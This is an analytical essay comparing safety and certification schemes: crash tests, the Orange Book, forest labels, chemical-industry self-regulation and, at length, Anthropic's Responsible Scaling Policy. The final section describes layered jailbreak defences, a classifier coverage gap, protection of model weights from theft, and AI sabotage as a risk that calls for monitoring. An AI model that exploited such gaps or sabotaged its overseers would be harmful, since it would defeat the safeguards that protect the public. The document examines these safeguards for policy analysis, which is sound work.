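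In September 2011 the people behind Acid3 removed the tests for SVG fonts and several other features. *Acid3 2011 Update* (van Kesteren, 2011) reproduces a statement by Ian Hickson, the test's main author, explaining that few websites used these features and that the official rules for them might change. Hickson did not want the test to prevent those changes. Some browser makers had avoided the features for the same reason, and the removal raised their scores, some to 100.

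This counts as relaxing the standard, but it was more a correction than a concession. The firms that had refused to pursue the last few points scored lower, but they had arguably made the better technical decision, so missing a target can mean that the target was badly chosen.

### What made companies respond

All these tests let outsiders compare products directly. The car ratings and Acid3 also gave credit for partial progress, like the graded rewards in Costrell's model.

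Buyers noticed the results, at least briefly. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, collected sales figures from 158 American Volvo dealers after the S60's success. They sold 267 S60s in the week before the announcement and 376 in the week after, a rise of 41 per cent. The week before was unusually slow, which exaggerates the rise, so the S60's share of all Volvo sales is a better guide. Among dealers who reported four weeks of sales, that share was 30 and 33 per cent in the two weeks before the announcement, 40 per cent in the week of the announcement and 39 per cent in the next. The figures stop there, so the effect may not have lasted.

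Competitors also saw the results, and they may have influenced companies more than buyers did. Few people choose a browser for its Acid3 score, yet Opera and WebKit raced to reach 100. Renault's response to the Laguna's three stars also suggests that the poor result embarrassed the company as well as threatening sales.

Repeating a test was fairly easy. A browser engineer could load Acid3 after every change and see the new score at once. Crash tests cost far more, but carmakers could pay Euro NCAP to test a car again. Volvo paid for the pole test on its three-star S70 to prove that the car's standard head airbags worked, and the rating rose to four stars. For the passenger-side test, IIHS accepted video and data from the carmaker's own crash test and did occasional checks. This let improved cars earn credit sooner, at some risk to the independence of the results.

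The testers also kept raising the requirements. IIHS gave its higher award for 2013 only to cars with a good or acceptable small overlap rating, and just 13 models qualified at first. The next year it required that rating for its basic award as well. For 2015 it required better automatic braking for the higher award, and 15 models lost that award as a result. Even so, the number of models with either award rose from 39 to 71 in a year.

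Raising a standard can discourage progress if companies expect every success to bring a tougher target, as in Yao's account of car-emission rules. That seems to have been less of a problem with these public tests. A company that hid what its cars could do would have given up a good rating while its competitors could still earn one, and it could respond to a tougher test when it next redesigned the car.

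### Whether cars were improving anyway

Cars were also becoming safer for other reasons, especially in Europe, where from October 1998 the law required front and side crash tests based on the same government research as Euro NCAP's. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, Ward credits the legal tests with halving deaths among car occupants. A company preparing for the law would have improved its star rating too, so much of the early progress could have happened without Euro NCAP. The spread of five-star cars is easier to attribute to the ratings, because Euro NCAP's pole test went beyond the legal requirements. However, carmakers had begun fitting head airbags before Euro NCAP introduced the test.

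SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, considers Euro NCAP's exact effect on safety difficult to determine. IIHS has been willing to give a number. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that improvements on the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. They attribute 3,592 of these to the driver-side small overlap test and 185 to the passenger-side one. For each year they calculated

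lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

where D is the number of deaths, E is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated cars, G is the share of cars with a good rating and G₀ is the share at the start. Suppose there were 1,000 deaths, good cars had a 20 per cent lower death rate, and their share had risen from 10 to 60 per cent. The formula gives 114 lives saved.

The calculation assumes that the share of good cars would never have risen without the tests. If it would have reached 35 per cent anyway, the tests saved 57 lives in the example instead of 114. Schumacher and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out newer cars without certain equipment, such as side airbags, once federal rules called for it. They also note that about 90 per cent of cars already had good side-impact ratings when the government added a pole test to its own ratings. These steps are reasonable,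 but they cannot show what carmakers would have done without the ratings, so the total is probably closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

The SUVs with uneven protection are better evidence that the small overlap test changed car design. General progress in engineering, or demand for stronger cars, would have improved both sides of a vehicle, but in at least four of the seven, the driver's side held up much better. IIHS was the only organisation running the test. Comparing two sides of the same car also rules out differences between manufacturers and model years. The comparison covers only seven models and doesn't measure how many lives the stronger metal saved.

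## Certification schemes with an easier rival

A carmaker that did badly in the small overlap test could not take an easier version elsewhere, because only IIHS ran it. But a computer company could aim for a lower security rating, a timber company could pick a different label, and a chemical company could join an industry programme that nobody inspected.

### The Orange Book

In the late 1960s the US armed forces wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. An expert panel warned in 1970 that no existing technology could protect classified information on a machine that uncleared people also used. The Air Force and other agencies paid for research, and by the late 1970s officials had decided that the government would publish criteria, companies would build products to meet them, and government evaluators would grade the results.

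The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, published the criteria in August 1983. They were nicknamed the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. Lipner (2015) reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed a project that aimed for the top grade. He recounts this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
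|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | – |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does and clears old data from reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Data carry labels such as "secret", and the system checks them against users' clearances | 28 |
| B2 | The design follows a formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | The developers also give a convincing argument that the design matches the model | 5 |
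| A1 | The developers write a formal specification of the design and prove that it matches the model | 4 |

(Some products went through several evaluations.)

The biggest step was from C2 to B1. In class C, the owner of a file decides who can read it, while from B1 upwards the system decides and the owner can't override it. The system also stops programs, including hostile ones hidden on the machine, from copying secret material into files that less trusted people can read.

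For A1, developers used an approved software tool to help prove that the design obeyed the security policy. They did not have to prove that the finished program followed the design. Earlier drafts had included a class A2, with proofs that extended to the source code, but the final version moved this to a speculative section called "beyond A1". By a 1987 estimate, a specialist could verify only two to six lines of code a day, and fewer than 200 people had the skills. At four lines a day, one specialist would have needed about ten years for a program of 10,000 lines.

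No product had an A1 rating when the book came out, but an early draft had named several systems in development that might qualify. One of them, Honeywell's SCOMP, earned the rating within about two years.

SCOMP then sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market it could reach with B3 by at most 5 per cent. The company stopped its work on proofs and aimed for B3. Fischer and Lyon predict this behaviour when a certifier offers a lower tier.

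### Why Digital Equipment stopped

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, came close to releasing its own A1 product. It began planning a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981. (A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls access to everything else.) A prototype was running by 1984, but customers did not begin full trials until late 1989. The trials went well and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

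Lipner, the manager who cancelled the product, says its market was too small. He had an interest in defending the decision, and some of the engineers thought there were enough customers. But by 1990 the product had clear handicaps. It ran on slow, ageing hardware and did not support Ethernet, which customers wanted for connecting their computers. It was built for many people sharing one machine, when users were moving to machines of their own. US export rules for B3 and A1 systems would have made it hard to sell even to close NATO allies.

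Developers and the demands of A1 both contributed to this delay. A team that has to keep a formal specification consistent with its code can't change direction quickly, and evaluation added more time. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after seven years of development, including five years of detailed evaluation. High security made products late and expensive, so fewer people bought them, and low sales raised the price per unit further.

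The government could have broken this circle by insisting on the higher classes, but its agencies often asked for strong security when they invited bids and then waived or weakened the requirement. Companies that had built for the strict standard lost to cheaper and more modern products. In 1973, the D.C. Circuit had feared that Ford would suffer in the same way.

Some of the weak demand reflected faults in the standard that a higher price or a firmer purchasing rule would not have fixed. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their records than about leaks, and they had no system of clearances for the labels to enforce. Even in the armed forces, a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with secure email found that strict label rules made the system almost unusable. Developers had to exempt some programs from the rules, and every exemption weakened the mathematical argument for the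 system's security.

### C2 by '92

Officials had expected companies to start at C2 and move up to higher ratings. They called B1 "training wheels" for the more serious levels above it. By 1990, however, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher.

Even the lower classes took longer than companies expected. An early draft had listed IBM's security add-on RACF as a likely C2 product, but it received only C1 in 1984. According to Lipner, people at the time blamed this on RACF not clearing old data from reused storage, because IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the system too much. A competing product did clear the data and earned C2. There were also disputes about what the criteria meant. One entry in the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also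 demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required very little, so companies hired staff to write documents that their own engineers never used.

The centre then changed its aim. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Companies had completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. Nobody began a new project aimed at B2 or above.

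This worked as a purchasing rule. Most large vendors put their standard operating systems through C2, so a government buyer could hardly avoid getting a rated one. The features that C2 required, such as logging and file permissions, are now common. Lipner is unsure whether vendors would have added them anyway, which is reasonable because businesses also wanted most of them.

A C2 rating could apply to a configuration that few customers used. In the summer of 1996, the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT covered only a machine with its floppy drives disabled and no network connection. Microsoft had met the standard as written, but a buyer would have learned little from the rating about the security of a networked office computer.

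Other countries had meanwhile set up their own schemes, partly because the American centre accepted only American vendors. Companies selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two rounds of preparation. In 1999 the Common Criteria, an international agreement, replaced both the American and the European criteria. Like the European criteria, it graded a product's security functions separately from how thoroughly they had been checked. Unlike the Orange Book, it allowed for simple products backed by very strong evidence, but it also gave buyers more to understand. Stephen Walker, who had launched the American programme, objected to a similar US draft because he thought people would pick whatever they liked and get hurt.

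In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products turned out to resist attack no better than unevaluated ones. This is the most damaging evidence against the certification schemes because it concerns the security of the products rather than the number of certificates issued. In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and replaced them with narrow tests of particular features.

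### When proofs became cheaper

The requirement dropped from the Orange Book as unrealistic proved achievable much later. In 2009 a research team published a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did exactly what its specification said. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the work took about 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material for 8,700 lines of code. When the team later added one feature, checking the kernel again took about a person-year.

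*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the original effort at about 22 person-years, while *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts it at 12, at a cost of about $350 per line. The lower figure probably leaves out general tools that the team built along the way. Effort rises with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Proof was therefore feasible for a small kernel but not for a complete operating system.

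AI has changed how much work formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times the length of the seL4 development.

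These proofs go deeper than A1 in one respect, because they cover the compiled code a computer runs, whereas an A1 proof covered only the design. A coding mistake that causes a memory error could therefore make one of Claude's proofs impossible, though it would not affect an A1 proof.

The Claude proofs also show much less about security than an A1 evaluation did. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that a particular test program will finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proof covers inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. A program could meet these conditions and still show a secret file to the wrong person, which the A1 policy existed to prevent. An A1 evaluation also covered a whole product, and people outside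 the vendor spent years examining it.

Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal comes closer to A1's purpose. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove that the machine code of Signal's main library keeps messages secret and confirms who sent them. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and a small program verified every step. But the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and chip descriptions that the program cannot check. If those lines describe the wrong property, the software may be unsafe even though the proof is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the new methods but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

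The Orange Book deserves little of the credit for the recent fall in the cost of code-level proofs. Its sponsors paid for early proof tools, but the fall came from general progress in AI, much as the electric car depended on batteries developed for phones. By the time the proofs became affordable, no government scheme was in place to require them. Officials could have kept "beyond A1" as a dormant class and reviewed every few years whether anyone could meet it. That would have cost very little, whereas forcing companies to attempt it in 1983 would have wasted a great deal of money.

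### Two labels for forests

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. Environmental groups turned to labels instead (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). These groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Independent auditors check forests against the FSC's rules, and products from forests that pass can carry its logo.

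The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and made participation a condition of membership. Companies at first reported on their own compliance, and independent audits came later.

Both labels grew. FSC covered roughly 20 million hectares of forest worldwide in 2000 and about 200 million by the late 2010s. SFI, which operates only in the United States and Canada, grew from around 50 million hectares in 2005 to around 150 million by 2020. By then, FSC covered less than half as much forest as SFI in those two countries, and some forests held both certificates.

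Most of the trade association's members had no label before they joined SFI, so much of its early growth brought some rules to land that had none. SFI's larger area therefore does not show that it took forests away from FSC. In Fischer and Lyon's model, that growth is a gain, provided those firms would not otherwise have chosen FSC. Customer pressure might have led some of them to do so, but nobody can say how many.

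The 2004 book *Governing Through Markets*, by Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom, follows the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. FSC won more support from companies where they depended on exports to customers who cared about the label, and less where they sold mainly at home or where forest ownership was split among many small landholders. The book also distinguishes two ways for a strict scheme to recruit firms. It can keep its standard and increase the pressure on firms until they accept it, or it can weaken the standard to suit them.

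In *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020) compared the requirements of the two American schemes over time to find out whether competition had weakened them. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether the schemes were both weakening, both strengthening or becoming less alike, partly because they defined strictness differently. The paper distinguishes three meanings of strictness: scope, the range of issues a standard covers; prescriptiveness, how far it tells firms what to do instead of leaving them to decide; and performance level, how much it demands.

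Two standards' rules on logging beside streams could differ in scope, prescriptiveness or performance level. They differ in scope if only one mentions streams, and in prescriptiveness if one asks for a plan to protect the water while the other forbids logging near the bank. If both forbid it, but one within 10 metres and the other within 30, they differ in performance level. A researcher who counted topics could rate that last pair equal, while one who measured distances would find them very different.

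Both schemes became more prescriptive, FSC more so than SFI. Judge-Lord and colleagues call this pattern "upwardly divergent", meaning that the easier standard rose but the gap widened. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. For example, a rule requiring better training for loggers might increase a firm's profits.

This is evidence that an easier label need not weaken a stricter one. It is weaker evidence that competition made the easier label stricter, because SFI also faced criticism from campaigners and large customers, and we can't observe how it would have changed without a rival. The industry's choice of cheap improvements fits Fischer and Lyon's account of how a trade association designs its label. The comparison covers only written rules in one country, and stricter rules protect forests only if auditors enforce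 them.

Large buyers decided how much the difference between the labels mattered. For years LEED, a leading American rating for green buildings, gave builders credit for using FSC wood but not SFI wood. In 2016 it gave SFI wood a way to earn the credit too, although SFI had not matched FSC's requirements. Builders who wanted the credit then had less reason to pay extra for the stricter label.

### A chemical industry code without inspectors

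Chemical companies feared stricter laws, but had no strict private label to compete with. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful firms suffered when their rivals were not.

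In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies had to work on reducing pollution, but the practices didn't specify by how much, and each company graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the programme, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

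Any firm could satisfy Responsible Care, so it was not an unmet standard, but it shows what happens when firms can get credit for a safety standard without proving that they meet it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme's effect on pollution with data on 3,606 American plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

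Federal law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and added up the results:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

Here e is the number of pounds released of each chemical and w is the weight given to that chemical, based on the government's rules on accidental spills. Companies had to report arsenic spills of one pound or more, but isopropyl alcohol spills only of 5,000 pounds or more, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

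They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant on the difference between its actual and predicted emissions. Suppose a plant's emissions fall from 30 to 24 in a year, while its predicted emissions fall from 20 to 12. The plant has become cleaner, but its excess has grown from 10 to 12, so it has improved less than its peers. This comparison matters because the industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and a company could have pointed to large cuts that only matched everyone else's.

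Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. Joining may have relieved the pressure on members and let campaigners and officials concentrate on other firms.

King and Lenox's study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care made members improve faster, but much weaker reason to think it slowed them down. When they compared each firm with itself over time, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it was unlikely to detect an effect even if there was one. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier.

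Later plant-by-plant comparisons also found no sign that members' plants had cut pollution more than similar plants elsewhere. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted for toxicity, had risen by 7 to 9 per cent relative to the others. The average for all plants was falling by about 6 per cent a year, so the difference was larger than a typical year's reduction.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included outside verification. Those changes addressed the weakness that King and Lenox had identified, but they came too late to improve the programme's record in the 1990s.

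Responsible Care did seem to help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that it reduced the harm that trouble at a member company did to the rest of the industry. That would not happen in Lerner and Tirole's model, where users know how lenient each certifier is. If Responsible Care reassured people while its members lagged, at least some of those people probably did not know how lenient it was.

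An industry body had more success in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and called the federal regulator its "gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Nuclear operators were also few and competed less with one another, so the threat of a shutdown was probably not the only reason they cooperated.

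### Who bought and who checked

The US government bought enough computers to make C2 normal, because vendors could meet it with products they already sold to everyone. It did not buy enough A1 systems, the most secure class, to pay for a separate product line, and it weakened demand by waiving the requirement. A large buyer can therefore raise a whole market to a modest standard more easily than it can sustain a small market for an extreme one. To sustain A1, the government would have had to pay for development or promise to buy the resulting systems.

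Certification delays did more damage in computing than they could in forestry. A forest changes so little during an audit that a certificate issued a year late is still accurate, but a computer may be obsolete after five years of evaluation. The strictest ratings therefore went to the oldest computer designs, and buyers who wanted those ratings had to pay more for slower machines with fewer features.

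Who paid the evaluators also mattered. Government teams carried out Orange Book evaluations, so they had no commercial reason to be lenient, but they also bore none of the cost of the extra documents they demanded. Forest owners pay their own auditors, and vendors pay the laboratories that carry out most Common Criteria evaluations. These auditors and laboratories therefore have a reason to finish quickly and keep the customer happy, which brings back the forum shopping that Lerner and Tirole describe. Responsible Care had no outside auditors to pay in its first years, because companies assessed themselves.

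Outsiders could tell the two forest labels apart mainly because environmental groups studied the rules and explained them to large buyers. Computer buyers could see that A1 was a higher grade than C2, but not whether a C2 product would resist an attack any better than an unrated one. In the chemical industry, King and Lenox could distinguish good performers from bad only because plants had to publish their emissions by law. They note that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries.

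## Anthropic's safety policy, 2023 to 2026

Like the chemical companies in Responsible Care, Anthropic wrote its own safety rules, judged its own compliance and could change the rules when it chose. Unlike them, it included requirements that no company could meet. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows a comparison between two standards that the same company faced under the same policy. Making Claude hard to jailbreak turned out to be within reach, but protecting Claude from the best-funded governments did not.

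Much of what outsiders know about the policy's effects inside Anthropic comes from Holden Karnofsky. He worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the February 2026 rewrite. He saw these events firsthand, but he was also defending a change he had spent a year arguing for.

### The promise to pause

The original policy required Anthropic to stop development if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

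Karnofsky says he had three aims for such policies. He wanted public promises to make companies work harder on safeguards, because falling short would be embarrassing. He wanted to make it easier for governments to require safety practices, by having several companies adopt them first. He also wanted regular testing to help people agree on how dangerous AI was becoming. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main aim, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people that impression.

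Anthropic had also written that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. METR had suggested an escape clause of this kind in its 2023 proposal, but a company would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the danger from its rivals, including lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was continuing even though this was no longer safe.

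METR's version assumed that a company would know when its models had become dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk from weapons-related misuse was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects AI companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A company that stopped work there would have little evidence to persuade others to stop.

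Anthropic could also loosen the rules without using the escape clause. In October 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had changed a test without updating the policy, although the wording arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one area had not established a required safety margin. The next version extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible and the lapses were small, but Anthropic was free to change rules it had failed to meet, unlike a carmaker subject to emission rules.

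| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less frequent and less prescriptive testing; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
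| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the automated research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower automated research threshold; fewer staff guaranteed the full Risk Reports |

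Some of these changes made the policy stricter by adding thresholds and giving outsiders a larger role. In version 2.1, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. The change received little attention, but it meant that when Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months later, it did not have to settle first how it would recognise a model that needed ASL-4.

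### Making Claude hard to jailbreak

ASL-3 required Anthropic's public models to withstand intensive attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan with four layers of defence. Vetted users, such as safety testers, could be given looser filters than the public. Classifiers would read each request, and each answer as the model wrote it, so they could stop a dangerous answer partway through. Other programs would check conversations afterwards, with a cheaper model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. When somebody found a new jailbreak, staff would retrain the classifiers to catch it.

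The best-known product of this work is Constitutional Classifiers, a system Anthropic trains using written rules about what content to allow and block. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized it largely because of pressure from the RSP. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something very like the policy.

Inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who should be exempt. Partners that sell Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. These people worked in different departments, had other priorities and did not all agree on what was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, a public goal gave them a shared reason to cooperate,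 and a senior manager, the Responsible Scaling Officer, tracked the decisions that affected it.

Anthropic also wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky says staff later objected to some proposed changes because the company would have to justify them in the next update. This enforcement is modest, but it affects everyday decisions that a threat to stop all development probably wouldn't affect.

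This account is stronger evidence than the order of events alone because it describes how the promise changed people's work. But it comes from one person with an interest in the outcome, and Karnofsky himself is unsure whether resisting jailbreaks on a few topics deserved so much effort.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers. As a result, the company raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Jailbreak tests measure how well classifiers work where they are running, so they can miss places where they aren't. Anthropic had built a strong defence in response to the goal but had not checked it thoroughly enough.

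### Which thieves to stop

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with permission to use the model weights should be unable to steal them. Karnofsky considers this unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. He says that under this reading, Anthropic would probably have met the standard even without its main new protections.

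The most important of these new protections limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Model weights are large files, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is easier to catch. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable investment, and that the standard also led Anthropic to expand its security staff. But he worries that focusing on weights took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

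In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic settled the question by choosing the interpretation that was easier to meet. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic argued that the danger ASL-3 addressed came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak that worked on every topic than through theft, and that few employees were able to steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023 or 2024. It changed the rule when the standard was about to apply, which is when Kleit's model predicts that relief will come. The public also could not tell how far the company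 had been from meeting the stricter reading.

### Protection against states

The policy left ASL-4 and ASL-5 vague, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps making models resistant to those attackers' jailbreaks. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this protection within about two years.

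Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed a pause by Anthropic alone, arguing that some competitors were close behind and would treat the pause as an opportunity, and that the company would look alarmist without clear evidence of danger.

The work on ASL-4 therefore lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3. According to Karnofsky, the goals were "daunting and abstract", and staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

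In Costrell's model, people stop trying when a standard is this far out of reach. Anthropic kept improving its security, but the standard put pressure on its assessments of its own models. If it declared that a model had crossed the relevant threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, which would set the company back enormously and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

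On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it wanted. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about the risk of sabotage by the model, and Anthropic published a sabotage report anyway. This was a sensible precaution because the required safeguard was only a document, but a company cannot take the same approach when the safeguard is protection from foreign intelligence services.

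It was as hard to believe that Anthropic would pause as that the EPA would shut down the car industry. But the government measured car emissions, while Anthropic tested its own models, so it could avoid a pause without lying by interpreting ambiguous test results optimistically.

Karnofsky had expected AI companies to object to requirements they couldn't meet, as carmakers had in 1970. He says he had also thought some of the requirements might turn out to be achievable. Anthropic probably had little reason to object in 2023, because ASL-4 was vague and seemed far away.

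### Separate plans and recommendations

The old policy was meant to recommend what the whole industry should do, assess the risk from Anthropic's models, and push the company to improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated these functions, keeping the recommendations in the policy but moving the assessments to regular Risk Reports and the company's goals to a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

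The recommendations remained demanding. Of these, version 3.4 states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that misuse or theft won't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous |
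| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses; advise governments on early detection | Stop well-funded teams too, probably with security near SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust | Report on the models' abilities, their monitoring and the risk | Show that the models won't sabotage people in ways that make a later catastrophe much likelier |
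| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security projects, full records of AI development, better tests and outside review | Stop state-backed teams, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for known weapons. For automated research, its plan falls far short of its recommendation. The plan consists mainly of projects, records and tests, while the recommendation is a level of protection that Anthropic does not claim it can reach.

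Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their level of safety before going ahead. Both conditions depend on information that companies keep secret about their unreleased models and safeguards, so the conditions may rarely apply. Karnofsky calls both the advantages and disadvantages of these clauses "pretty low".

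Anthropic has replaced a promise to stop with a requirement to give reasons. If it decides that AI poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain that reasoning in a report, which its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky thinks goals should be achievable, and gives the example of a five-kilometre run, which he finishes faster when he tries to beat his own best time than when he aims for the world record. Anthropic therefore asked the people who would do the work whether each goal on the Roadmap was achievable. Karnofsky also thinks a goal should remain worthwhile if circumstances change, because a company that commits to the wrong project may neglect a better one.

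The laboratory evidence supports only part of this view, since Locke's participants kept working hard at goals they rarely reached. But Anthropic's engineers could turn to other security work, so they are more like the students in the airline simulation who lost commitment to a very hard profit goal.

The most direct criticism comes from Mowshowitz, who argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has promised to make a good argument for safety while keeping the right to decide what counts as one. He concludes that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. He accepts that nobody can list every danger in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign that Anthropic could not name any clear limits.

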